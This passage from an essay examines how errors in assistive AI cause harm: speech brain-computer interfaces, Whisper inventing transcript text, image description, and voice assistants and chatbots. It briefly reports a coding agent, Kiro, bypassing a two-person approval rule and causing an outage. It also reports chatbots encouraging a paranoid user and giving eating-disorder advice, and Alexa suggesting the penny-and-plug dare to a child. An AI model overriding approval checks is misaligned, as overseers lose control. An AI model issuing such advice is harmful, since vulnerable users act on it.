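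That protection may not last. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which Harrell wrote with Card, he names a decoder that goes straight from brain to voice in real time as one of the three improvements he most wants. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes such a system, which lets its user raise the pitch for a question, stress a word and even produce short melodies. This gives the user guidance control that text can't. Without it, a listener may hear the question "You called her?" as an accusation. But a user who speaks directly can't withdraw a wrong word before anyone hears it. A veto would stop only the rest of the sentence, and a simultaneous text display would help the user notice the mistake but not prevent it.

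### Speech that nobody meant to make

Without executory control, a device might voice something the user never chose to say. This could do more damage than a decoding error, because the sentence might accurately report what the user thinks. If a man's device tells his wife that he finds her visits tiring, and he has thought so, he can't honestly deny it.

Kunz and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about this risk, since their decoders turned open-ended thoughts mostly into gibberish. The team also tried a keyword that the user imagines to switch the decoder on. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* calls such safeguards candidates, because nobody has validated them for private inner speech in spontaneous use. Asking people to imagine sentences is also an easy test. In an argument, a user may rehearse a cruel reply in her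 head and decide not to say it, and that rehearsal may resemble attempted speech more closely than idle thought does.

When Harrell fell asleep with his decoder running, it sometimes detected speech and produced what his researchers call nonsense "sentences". The *Peer Review File* counts 3,714 of these from periods when he was apparently tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 sentences from when he was alert. The team inferred his state mainly from eye tracking, and treated him as tired or asleep if the tracker had recorded nothing for at least two minutes. On 37% of the days, the decoder produced at least five sentences while he was apparently tired or asleep.

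These sentences show that the software could begin a sentence when he had not decided to speak. They are not evidence that it was revealing his dreams. The mistakes were harmless because they appeared only on a screen beside him while he slept. A device that turned brain activity directly into sound would have spoken them aloud.

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues explain that the brain area these devices record from is active when a person hears speech as well as when she produces it. A decoder could therefore also pick up a visitor's words, and the visitor might take the output for the user's reply.

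Harrell can switch off speech detection, which is a direct form of executory control. His system also has a "privacy mode", but the name could mislead. This mode stops the system from saving his neural data and sentences, while the decoder still works as normal. It protects him from researchers who might read his conversations later, but it doesn't prevent a private thought from appearing in front of his family.

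### What happened in 183,060 sentences

Most arguments about speech BCIs predate any long record of someone living with one. Card and colleagues published such a record for one man, Harrell, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. He used the system at home on 444 of 653 days and rated 92.3% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

| Harrell's rating | Share | Approximate number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
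| Correct at the first attempt | 53.3% | 97,600 |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% | 23,600 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 47,800 |
| Remainder | 7.7% | 14,100 |

The remainder comes to about 32 sentences per day of use, but these may not be the most dangerous ones. One sentence that Harrell rated incorrect ended with a request for "the premium waters for the anna doll", which would have puzzled anyone who heard it. He said that one word was wrong in another sentence, "thank you and i will have this later", but a listener would not know that there was an error.

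The more worrying errors are therefore among the 47,800 sentences in the third row, which apparently include those with one wrong word. Harrell's threshold for "mostly correct" was about two thirds of the words being right. If somebody tries to say "Please do not stop my treatment" and the decoder drops "not", the sentence means the opposite, but it would still count towards the 92.3% because five of the six words are right.

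Harrell rated the sentences himself, and nobody else could know what he had tried to say, but there are reasons to trust his ratings. The researchers told him to call a sentence correct only if it matched exactly, so "cats" was wrong if he had meant "cat". He also knew that they used his ratings to retrain the decoder, so careless answers would have made his device worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences. Where his intention was hazy, however, his rating can only record whether he accepted the sentence, which is closer to measuring ownership than accuracy.

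Some sentences had no rating. Harrell said he switched the feature off three or four times a week, either because he had moved too far from the eye tracker or because he needed to talk quickly in an emergency. He estimated that these sentences were probably less than 1% of the total. Card and colleagues do not explain how they counted them, or whether the total includes the sentences from his sleep. Together the two groups would make up about 3% of all sentences. Even if the team had wrongly counted all of them as correct, the true figure would be about 89%.

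The accuracy of over 99% that Card and colleagues report comes from a different kind of test, in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen and the researchers could compare the words. He was trying to speak aloud, at about 31 words per minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing the words silently because it tired him less. In the copying test, silent speech was faster, at about 50 words per minute, but only 96.5% accurate. If every word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct about 70% of the time. His 53.3% is lower, partly because of older decoders and a software fault that the team fixed on day 412 after his surgery. He also often ran several sentences together, which gave each entry more chances to contain an error. Conversation is probably also harder to decode, and Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy there was not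 consistently as high as with prompted sentences.

During the study, he gained more ways to correct a sentence before others heard it. At first he could correct nothing on screen. From day 227 he could choose from the five most likely versions of a sentence, which didn't help if the right one was missing. From day 462 he could replace single words from a list of suggestions, and from day 505 he could add and delete words. The sentences he corrected successfully averaged 10.5 words, of which he changed an average of 1.33. He thought he got the whole sentence right 30 to 40% of the time when he opened the correction screen.

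The computer read a sentence aloud only if he chose, so he could in principle stop every error he noticed from being heard. Someone sitting beside him could still read the words on the screen as he attempted them, and the display also showed recent sentences to help the people he was talking to follow the conversation. He could check the wording of an email or text message before anyone else saw it.

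The study does not measure how often a wrong sentence misled someone, so it can't show whether these errors hurt Harrell or the people around him. It does show that fluent errors are routine for a skilled user with good equipment, and that he kept his job and his friendships while making them. Most of his errors probably did no more harm than a misheard word on the telephone. But his family and colleagues had time to learn how the device goes wrong, and a doctor or police officer who met him once would not.

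### When the software drafts the reply

Many more people use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tools, which supplement or replace speech and range from letter boards to eye-controlled typing. Typing with the eyes is slow, and some AAC tools now use a language model to suggest whole replies.

A speech BCI looks for the sentence that best fits what the user tried to say, even if a language model distorts the result. A tool that drafts a reply from the other person's last remark may have no such attempt to work from. The scoring formula would then lose its term for the user's signal and keep only the probability of the words. The user contributes by accepting or refusing a draft. She keeps executory control, since nothing is said until she selects it, but she may have almost no guidance control.

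*Why So Serious?* (2024) explores how much say to give AAC users over what they express, using humorous comments as the test. Humour suits this test because a joke usually fails if it arrives a minute late, and may not feel like the user's own if it is in someone else's style. Five AAC users tried four interfaces. The first offered finished comments that they could only accept or reject. The second let them pick keywords for the comment, the third let them choose which part of the conversation to joke about, and the fourth let them pick keywords and then develop these through associations. The last two give the user more say in what the joke is about, but each extra choice takes time, and the conversation moves on meanwhile.

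A study with five people can't establish how much speed AAC users in general would give up for authorship. One participant also needed a researcher to enter her selections, because her own device could not connect to the internet, so the speed she experienced would have differed from that of everyday use.

Whether a reply drafted by the software belongs to the user depends partly on what she could have said instead. She may choose a suggested joke because it is exactly what she was thinking, in which case she owns it by Maslen and Rainey's definition, or because it is the least bad of three suggestions and typing her own would take two minutes. Her friends hear the same joke either way. If she settles for the least bad suggestion every day, they may come to know a personality that is partly produced by the software.

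Deaf people face a related choice when they consider text-to-speech. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), one participant described using slang associated with their identity, and another said that typing back and forth made it easier to "control my narrative". Several disliked the idea of a synthetic copy of their own voice, partly for privacy reasons. A familiar voice is therefore not always welcome, and although it makes correct sentences more personal, it also gives false ones more authority.

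The participants worried about speed too, because a delay might make the other person lose patience. Yet one of them preferred pen and paper for one-to-one conversations, "especially in medical settings". Another said they couldn't tell whether the device was running or whether the other person could hear it. A deaf user may also not hear that a word is mispronounced or missing, and so has less chance than Harrell of catching an error before a doctor acts on it.

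### The harm of silence

The best reply to these arguments is that being unable to speak also harms people every day. Before the BCI, Harrell could talk through expert interpreters at 6.8 words per minute or type with a head-controlled mouse at 6.3. With the BCI he averaged 56. A ten-word sentence that now takes him about 11 seconds would have taken almost a minute and a half through an interpreter, who might also have misunderstood him.

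Communicating slowly kept Harrell out of group conversations as well as long ones. In his article with Card, he recalls that other people could translate only "a tiny percentage" of what he wanted to express, and that they needed near silence to do it. He now reads to his seven-year-old daughter, talks through problems at school with her and joins in when her friends are being noisy. He says this lets him take on some of the parenting that had fallen to his wife.

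Harrell's account counters the ethicists' argument using the same premises. If a false sentence is serious because of its effect on relationships and identity, silence is serious for the same reason. A father who can't joke with his daughter isn't presenting himself to her accurately, even if no machine has misquoted him. A fair assessment therefore has to compare the decoder's errors with the conversations he would have missed without it. Removing the language model would also be a poor alternative if it made his sentences garbled again.

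For Harrell the comparison clearly favours the BCI, and he says he can't fathom life without it. But he is one man, with a supportive family and a research team that kept improving the system at his request. His overall verdict also doesn't settle what risk of error he should accept in each sentence. Stopping to fix a wrong word in a bedtime story would spoil the story and prevent very little harm, but a wrong word about ending treatment could lead to a death, so a minute of checking would be well worth it.

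*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that a confirmation step can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a speaker's turn. Emergencies are the hardest case because an error and a delay can both be disastrous. Harrell switches off the rating step when he needs to speak quickly. If his ventilator tube came loose, he would probably do better to get a garbled warning out at once than a perfect one ten seconds later.

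## Wrong information given to users who cannot easily check it

Harrell can catch many of his decoder's mistakes because he knows what he was trying to say. But a deaf woman reading live captions of her doctor can't tell if they include a sentence he never said, because she can't hear him. Similarly, a blind man who asks his phone which medicine he is holding can't check the answer against the label.

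Both of them can catch some errors. The woman can watch the doctor's lips, and she may notice text appearing while his mouth is closed, though not on a phone call or when he turns to his screen. She can also use common sense. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader can easily correct to "orchestra violins". But speech recognisers also make errors that look plausible, and she can't catch those with common sense.

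### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes adds whole sentences to a transcript. It writes a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far:

P(text | audio) = P(word 1 | audio) × P(word 2 | word 1, audio) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, audio) × …

When someone speaks clearly, the audio makes one next word far more probable than the others. During a long pause, the audio doesn't make any word stand out, so Whisper's choice depends mostly on the earlier words and on patterns from its training data. Each invented word then influences the next, so one wrong guess can lead to a whole invented sentence.

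Koenecke and colleagues studied a recording in which the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In one run, Whisper added an instruction to put softened butter in a mixing bowl. In another, it added sticks dipped in egg wash. Both additions would suit a recipe but had no basis in the recording.

Other additions seem to come from online video. Whisper sometimes ends a transcript by thanking people for watching. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), which tested speech recognisers on older Dutch adults, attributes similar phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

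In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where a transcript can lose its connection to the audio. They took two recognisers designed differently from Whisper and skipped one processing block at a time. Skipping a middle block changed little, but skipping the last block of the encoder, the part that processes the audio, changed the transcript of nearly every utterance. The connection therefore seems to depend heavily on that last block. Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Smallest AI, call a failure there a precondition for invented text but don't claim to have found the full cause of such text.

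### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice each in April and May 2023. The recordings came from an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. Invented text usually differed between runs, so the team looked for recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those by hand.

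They confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The archive material came to nearly 40 hours, so this is about one case every 13 minutes. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invented text that Whisper repeats exactly.

The team classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. This broad category includes "Thank you for watching!", which a deaf reader would probably ignore, and the claim that somebody "killed a number of people", which Whisper added to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Invented medical facts are more worrying because they can pass for real ones. When one speaker described a viral illness, Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

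Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Pauses are one likely reason, since recordings of people with aphasia had no clear speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because within the aphasia group that share was only slightly higher for recordings with invented text (42.4%) than for the rest (40.6%).

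These figures are out of date. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the team retested the 187 recordings and found invented text in only 12. That spring, Whisper had invented text in 312 of 374 runs on the same recordings, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. It was also uneven, as nine of the 12 remaining cases came from speakers with aphasia.

In a later paper from the same group, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services, but they had collected the transcripts in October 2023, before that update. They found invented text only in Whisper's output, and 53 of the 56 cases they confirmed came from speakers with aphasia. When they edited recordings, for instance by adding a few seconds of silence, Whisper invented text for 85 edited files from the aphasia group and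 65 from the control group, so silence can apparently lead to invented text whether or not the speaker has aphasia.

All six services also made more ordinary mistakes with aphasic speech. The usual measure of these is the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

The word error rate is the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words the person said. Across the six services, the rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group.

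Like Harrell's "mostly correct" rating, a word error rate treats every word alike, which makes it a poor guide to harm. Suppose a doctor tells the deaf woman, "Take one of these tablets each morning with some food." One caption reads "take one of the tablet each morning with sum food". Another gets the sentence right but adds "then double it". Both have three errors for the ten words spoken, a rate of 30%. She can work out what the first caption should say, but she has no reason to doubt the second and might take too many tablets.

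A literal transcript isn't always best. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how they would like software to transcribe a halting sentence. All six chose the version without fillers, false starts or repetitions because it was closest to what they had meant. But a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need a transcript that includes every repetition.

### Whether newer systems have fixed this

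More recent tests often use recordings that contain no speech, because the correct transcript is then empty and any text is an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version on a different test set.

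The gap between those figures shows how much the choice of sounds matters. Neither figure measures how often invented text appears in a real conversation, where most of the audio is speech, but they show that the underlying weakness remained after the improvements of 2023.

Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal activity differs when it is about to invent text. Adjusting that activity reduced the rate of invented text to 27.33% but slightly increased errors on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke's team had identified, although it repeated itself on ten of them.

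A captioning service could also detect silence first and transcribe only the rest, but this has a drawback for the people most affected. Koenecke and colleagues' measure of pauses counted very weak speech as silence. A filter that did the same might delete the words of someone with a faint voice, leaving the deaf woman with a missing sentence instead of an invented one.

Weaknesses in Whisper can also spread to other recognisers, because developers train them on its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as two examples. The weaknesses don't always carry over in full. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes an earlier study that found Distil-Whisper less prone than the original to invent text in long recordings.

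*Calm-Whisper* also suggests that reviewers can recognise and filter out most text that Whisper invents during speech. That may be true of an editor who has the recording and time to listen, but it doesn't help a deaf person in the middle of a conversation, and it might not help a doctor who reads appointment notes weeks later. Mei and colleagues cite press reports that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than seven million appointments.

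For some speakers, ordinary mishearing is still the larger problem. Dysarthria is a group of disorders in which damage to the nerves or muscles makes speech slurred, weak or irregular. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, cut the average rate from 71% to 32% by training models on dysarthric speech. The best results came from retraining only the part that processes the audio, which suggests that the errors came more from processing the speech sounds than from predicting the words.

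Telling a general-purpose model about a speaker's condition hasn't made it better at recognizing their speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave ten models that accept both sound and text increasingly detailed clinical profiles, without retraining them. Their accuracy stayed flat or fell. One model seemed to improve, but only because it invented less text.

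At an error rate of 32%, almost one word in three is wrong, so a reader can at least tell that the captions are unreliable. The speaker still has to repeat herself or give up.

### Asking twice

Koenecke's team found invented text by transcribing the same audio twice, and a user could run a similar check. If two captioning programs disagree about what a doctor said, a deaf patient knows that at least one is wrong and can ask the doctor to write it down.

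She learns much less when two programs agree. Whisper produces some stock phrases again and again when there is no speech, and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* lists the most common ones so that software can remove them. Two programs built on Whisper could easily produce the same phrase.

A blind person checking an image description faces the same difficulty. Suppose a man photographs a box of tablets and his phone reads the strength as 10 milligrams, when the printed strength is 100. If such descriptions are wrong one time in 20, and a second app made its mistakes independently, both would be wrong only one time in 400. But if a fold in the box hides the last zero, a second app working from the same photograph is missing the same digit, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in 20. Turning the box and taking a new picture would be a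 better test than sending the old picture to another app.

A blind user may not know that he needs to check the software's answer, because he cannot see that a photograph is blurred or that a thumb covers half the label. Unless the software mentions the problem, its answer will sound as confident as it would for a clear photograph.

Touch can help if the box has braille or the tablets have an unusual shape. Calling a sighted friend is probably the safest check for medicine, but he then gives up some of the independence he wanted from the app. He could reasonably risk a wrong answer about a tin of soup.

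Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a blind man's phone names the right medicine but leaves out that it expired last year, a second description may leave it out too, and the first gives him no reason to ask about the date. A deaf woman reading captions of what her doctor says can notice omissions more easily, because she can see the doctor's lips moving while no text appears.

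### Being misheard

An error can also harm a person who notices it at once. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel et al. (2023) tested how people are affected when a voice assistant fails to understand them. In an earlier study they cite, speech recognisers from five companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Kaufman, one of the team, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek To Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* that such errors can affect "self-esteem or your sense of belonging".

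The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white people who already used voice technology at least several times a week. Each joined a video call and gave a voice assistant a series of everyday requests, such as checking the weather or setting a timer. The researchers simulated the assistant by playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice, so the participants' accents had no effect on the errors.

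The team randomly assigned participants to one of two scripts. Five of the 14 replies (35.7%) were wrong in one script, and one of the 14 (7.1%) was wrong in the other. Some errors were admissions of failure, such as "I didn't understand what you said". Others were confident mistakes. A request for Lionel Richie's "Hello" produced Adele's song of the same name, and the 30-second timer ran for 13 seconds.

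Afterwards, participants filled in standard psychological questionnaires about their current emotions, self-consciousness, self-esteem, feelings about the social groups they belonged to, and opinion of the assistant.

Black participants who heard more errors were more self-conscious than those who heard fewer. They also had less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of both their social groups and the assistant. The team had also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but didn't list it in their summary of the effects. White participants differed little between the two scripts. The errors seemed to lower their self-esteem, but significantly less than they lowered that of Black participants.

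Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average when it made few errors and 4.46 when it made many. The difference is almost one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. White participants rated it slightly higher when it made more errors, but chance could explain that.

Wenzel et al. interpret these results as the effect of a microaggression, a small everyday slight that reminds people of a prejudice against their group. On this account, "I didn't understand" reminds Black users of a stereotype about how they speak, while white users just blame the machine. The results fit this account, but Black participants may also have had more experience with assistants that failed them, so another failure could have been wearing even if they didn't think of the stereotype. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and in daily life both effects probably reinforce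 each other.

The low-error script was also better than any assistant the participants were likely to own. The results therefore compare a bad assistant with a nearly perfect one, and closing the real gap between 35% and 19% could have a smaller effect.

### Frustration, distress and withdrawal

Participants filled in the questionnaires right after a single session, so the drop in mood and self-esteem may have lasted only a few hours. Wenzel et al. acknowledge this and say they have begun a field study with diaries and repeated measurements. They suggest that repeated errors might contribute to depression or anxiety, as repeated slights from other people can, but their experiment didn't test this.

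Evidence from daily life is less controlled. *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive* (Mengesha et al., 2021) found that recognition errors had psychological and behavioural effects on African American users. Wenzel et al. describe it as a diary study in which participants felt that the technology wasn't designed with them in mind and that they had to adjust their speech to make it work. A habit of adjusting one's speech for a machine lasts longer than brief irritation, but it isn't the same as lasting distress.

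A user who is tired of this could stop using the assistant. Someone who can check the weather on a phone would lose little, but Wenzel et al. point out that a disabled Black user might lose a tool she depends on as well as suffer the psychological effect. Aphasia often impairs typing and writing too, so a person with aphasia who gives up on speech recognition can have few alternatives.

Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia, five of whom used speech recognition often or frequently. Only one said that it worked "not well at all". The respondents belonged to a university resource group and had agreed to answer an online survey about the technology, so they were unlikely to include people who had abandoned it.

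Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, asked how an assistant could reduce the harm after making an error. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of them from more than one culture, who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. Participants told a story about a frustrating exchange and drew their assistant as a person. From this the researchers identified six kinds of harm that result from poor recognition and proposed three kinds of repair: occasional affirmations of the user's identity, more cultural sensitivity, and wording that moves the blame away from the user.

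Redirecting blame has some experimental support. Wenzel et al. cite a study by Cuadra and colleagues in which people responded better when an assistant admitted that it seemed to have made a mistake and tried to correct it than when it said "Sorry, I didn't get that". Affirmations seem riskier, because a compliment from a machine that keeps failing could easily sound insincere. Wenzel and Kaufman note that such interventions work better when they are subtle and don't treat the person as vulnerable.

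Any repair also depends on the assistant detecting its error. In three of the five errors in the 2023 script, the assistant admitted failure, and it could reword those admissions. It could do nothing about the other two, the wrong song and the short timer, until the user complained.

### Missing the signs of distress

A conversational system can interpret every word of a message correctly and still misread the person who wrote it. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are watching him through the walls and asks how to secure his flat. A chatbot that replies with advice on locks answers his question but treats a sign of possible psychosis as a home-security problem. He can't easily check the reply because it fits what he already fears.

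Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures of this kind in simulated conversations. They started with 18 real cases in which a chatbot had reportedly contributed to serious harm, three for each of six conditions, including psychosis, depression and suicide. They used these cases to generate 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. The user's messages became more alarming in stages based on clinical models. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, replied to the messages, and a fifth, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

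It judged that 52.95% of the replies improved the situation, 36.97% worsened it, and the rest made no difference. The four models tended to do worse with elderly users.

The 36.97% figure is too broad to be a rate of misreading. In one scenario, a model accepted an adult's belief that his neighbours were a threat and encouraged him to act first, which fits the definition. But the real cases also included chatbots that gave explicit advice on restricting calories to people seeking help with an eating disorder. A chatbot that recognises the disorder but still gives this advice has understood its user well enough and responded badly.

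The study included no patients, so it can't show that anybody came to harm. The grading is also uncertain. The grader, GPT-5-mini, came from the same company as GPT-5, which helped to write the scenarios and was one of the models tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave the grader a description of the scenario with each reply but left out the earlier messages to keep the judgements independent. This may have made some replies harder to judge. For example, if a woman who has written about wanting to die now writes that she feels calm and has given away her cat, a cheerful reply looks kind to a reader who has seen only that message.

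## How far physical and non-physical harm really differ

A prosthetic leg that breaks its wearer's hip and a chatbot that misses the signs of a planned suicide are hard to rank against each other. They are easier to compare on five separate measures. Severity is how badly an error can hurt someone, and speed is how soon the damage follows. Reversibility is how fully anyone can undo the damage. Noticeability is whether somebody can tell something has gone wrong, and spread is how far the harm reaches beyond the user.

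| Measure | Physical example | Non-physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A leg misreads the stairs and its wearer breaks a hip | A decoder drops "not" from "do not stop my treatment" and the patient dies |
| Speed | A wheelchair turns into the road within a second | A brother passes on a false message the next day |
| Reversibility | An arm knocks over a cup and a carer mops up | An agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs |
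| Noticeability | A wheelchair crushes a foot that has no feeling | A phone reads 100 milligrams as 10 to a blind man |
| Spread | A wheelchair knocks down a pedestrian | A coding agent takes a cloud service offline for 13 hours |

The cloud outage is the only example here that isn't invented. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro, given a bug to fix, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and cut off a service in mainland China. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent.

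Physical and non-physical errors can both kill, so they differ less in severity than one might expect. They differ more in how many things have to go wrong before someone is hurt. A prosthetic leg in the wrong mode can make its wearer fall without any further mistake, while a false sentence causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. That person may stop and think first, which is a good reason to treat movement errors as a special case.

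Speed supports the same view. Somebody can prevent the damage only if:

time to notice + time to react < time until the damage

The woman whose wheelchair turns towards the road needs about a second to notice and push back, and she may not have that long. The brother with the false message has a day to catch the mistake, but extra time helps only if something draws attention to the error. A blind man might hold a box of tablets for an hour before he swallows any, and that hour won't help him if he has no reason to doubt that his phone identified them correctly.

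Physical errors are usually easier to notice than non-physical ones, because people can feel a machine moving them, but they aren't always easier to undo. A broken hip may never heal fully, while a deleted file can be restored in minutes if there is a backup, and perhaps never if there isn't. A robot arm can only hit people within its reach, but a false message can travel anywhere, which is the clearest argument against the view that movement is what matters. Physical devices also share software, though, so a faulty update to a prosthetic leg could trip thousands of wearers on the same day.

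### Advice that a person carries out

A system with no moving parts can still injure someone if a person does what it suggests. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl who was doing physical challenges at home asked Amazon's Alexa for another one. It told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021). This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and later said her daughter was too smart to try it. No injury was reported.

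According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child* (2021), the answer reportedly came from an online article that warned readers about such dares. If so, the software repeated the dare without the warning. This is a case of wrong content, because the girl wanted a challenge, but not one that could electrocute her. Livdahl posted about it on a Sunday, and by late Monday she said Amazon seemed to have fixed it.

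The girl could refuse and her mother could step in, whereas a man with a fork coming towards his mouth may have neither safeguard. That difference is a reason to think movement is the main danger, but it doesn't hold for every piece of bad advice. If a blind man needs 100 milligrams and his phone misreads the strength of his tablets as 10 milligrams, he may take ten of them. His good sense doesn't protect him, because ten tablets would be the right dose if the phone were correct.

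*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems. In 36 of them, a person acted on a system's output, and 31 of those involved real harm. In 380, the system itself acted, and 124 of those involved real harm.

The shares are 86% and 33%, but they don't show that advice is more dangerous than action, because many records come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness without harming anyone. The two classes that contain such demonstrations and responsible disclosures make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. Bad advice probably tends to enter the catalogue after it has harmed someone. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating any of these shares as failure rates.

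### Errors that mainly frighten or humiliate

A moving machine can also do harm that is mostly emotional. Suppose a feeding arm mistakes a man's smile for an open mouth and smears soup across his face in a restaurant. He is not injured, but he may let his carer feed him from then on and so lose the independence the arm gave him.

There is little direct evidence for this kind of harm. The closest is Naseri and colleagues' experiment with amputees in a harness, but its ratings measured stability, not whether the walkers became afraid or trusted the prosthetic leg less afterwards.

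*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* (Bergeron, Iorio-Morin et al., 2023) lists stigma and damage to a person's sense of identity among the risks of brain implants that control movement. These risks come from having the implant, not from a particular wrong movement. None of the 17 trials it covers admitted anyone under 18, so the trials can't show how a child would react to an arm that moved against her wishes.

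A clearer case of refusal involved a device that doesn't move. The OECD's *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Alexa made sexually inappropriate comments to a four-year-old girl in Texas and that her mother removed every Alexa device from their home. The same reaction to a feeding arm or a wheelchair is plausible, and the user would lose more. It might also go unrecorded, because a person who quietly stops using a device has no injury to report.

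### Who answers for an act nobody intended

The law usually holds people responsible for voluntary acts, as Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*. A spasm that pushes a joystick is not voluntary. So when a device moves or speaks without its user meaning it to, the user may not be legally responsible, even though they were operating it and seem the obvious person to blame.

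The user may still have been negligent earlier. For example, a man whose brain-controlled wheelchair has swerved twice that morning could foresee the danger of driving it through a crowded market. But negligence depends on what is reasonable, and Chandler and colleagues expect that using an imperfect prosthesis will often be reasonable for someone with no other way to communicate. The same reasoning would probably apply to someone with no other way to move.

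A clinician could be at fault for fitting a device badly or failing to explain its limits. Doctors also take a risk when they act on a decoder's output. If a surgeon removes a kidney for donation because the donor's device output "yes", and a court later rules that the consent was invalid, the operation could be a crime. An honest mistake about consent is often a defence, but typically only for someone who took reasonable steps to check. Chandler and colleagues note that the law would have to clarify what those steps are for a decoder.

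The maker of a defective product may owe compensation even if it wasn't careless. But sometimes the user behaved sensibly, the clinician did a good job, and the device was as safe as anyone could expect. The injured person then bears the loss unless insurance or a public scheme covers it.

### Defamation, threats and testimony through a decoder

Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. Suppose a woman tries to tell a visitor "my carer never stole from me", her speech BCI drops "never", and the carer loses his job. She didn't choose to accuse him, but a court would have to ask whether it was reasonable for her to speak through a device that she knew sometimes dropped words.

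Chandler and colleagues recommend letting users hear and approve a message before anyone else receives it, or at least letting them signal an error straight afterwards. A confirmation step would probably have saved the carer's job. It also makes an approved sentence harder to disown, because the woman could no longer blame the decoder alone if she had seen the accusation on her screen and pressed "speak".

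Threats raise a similar problem about intention. Chandler and colleagues draw on prosecutions in which defendants say they downloaded illegal images by accident. In those cases, courts consider how many steps the download took and how complicated they were. By the same reasoning, a threat that someone assembled by selecting many words one at a time looks more deliberate than a single word. This test is weaker if a language model drafts whole replies, because one tap can then send a complete threat.

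Courts need the opposite assurance about testimony, that the words are the witness's own. In one sexual assault case, a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities testified with a Dynavox, a computer that speaks words its user types or selects. A support worker had asked her yes/no questions to learn which statements she wanted stored on it. The trial court excluded the stored statements as hearsay (a report of what someone said outside court) but accepted her answers to yes/no questions. The appeal court upheld the conviction, ruling that using the device was not hearsay when she was present and could answer questions directly with the words she wanted.

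That reasoning is less reassuring for a speech BCI. Lawyers can question the witness, but every answer passes through the same decoder. If the decoder gets a name wrong once, it may do so each time they ask. Spelling the name on a letter board would be a better check than repeating the question.

Chandler and colleagues also point out that an observer can watch a person touch icons but can't see how a decoder turns brain activity into words. They worry that predictive algorithms could bring decoded speech closer to facilitated communication, which has led to unreliable accusations of abuse. Refusing all such testimony would be dangerous too, because abusers are safer when their victims can't testify. In a survey they cite, 45% of 40 adults who used AAC had experienced crime or abuse.

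### What European law compensates

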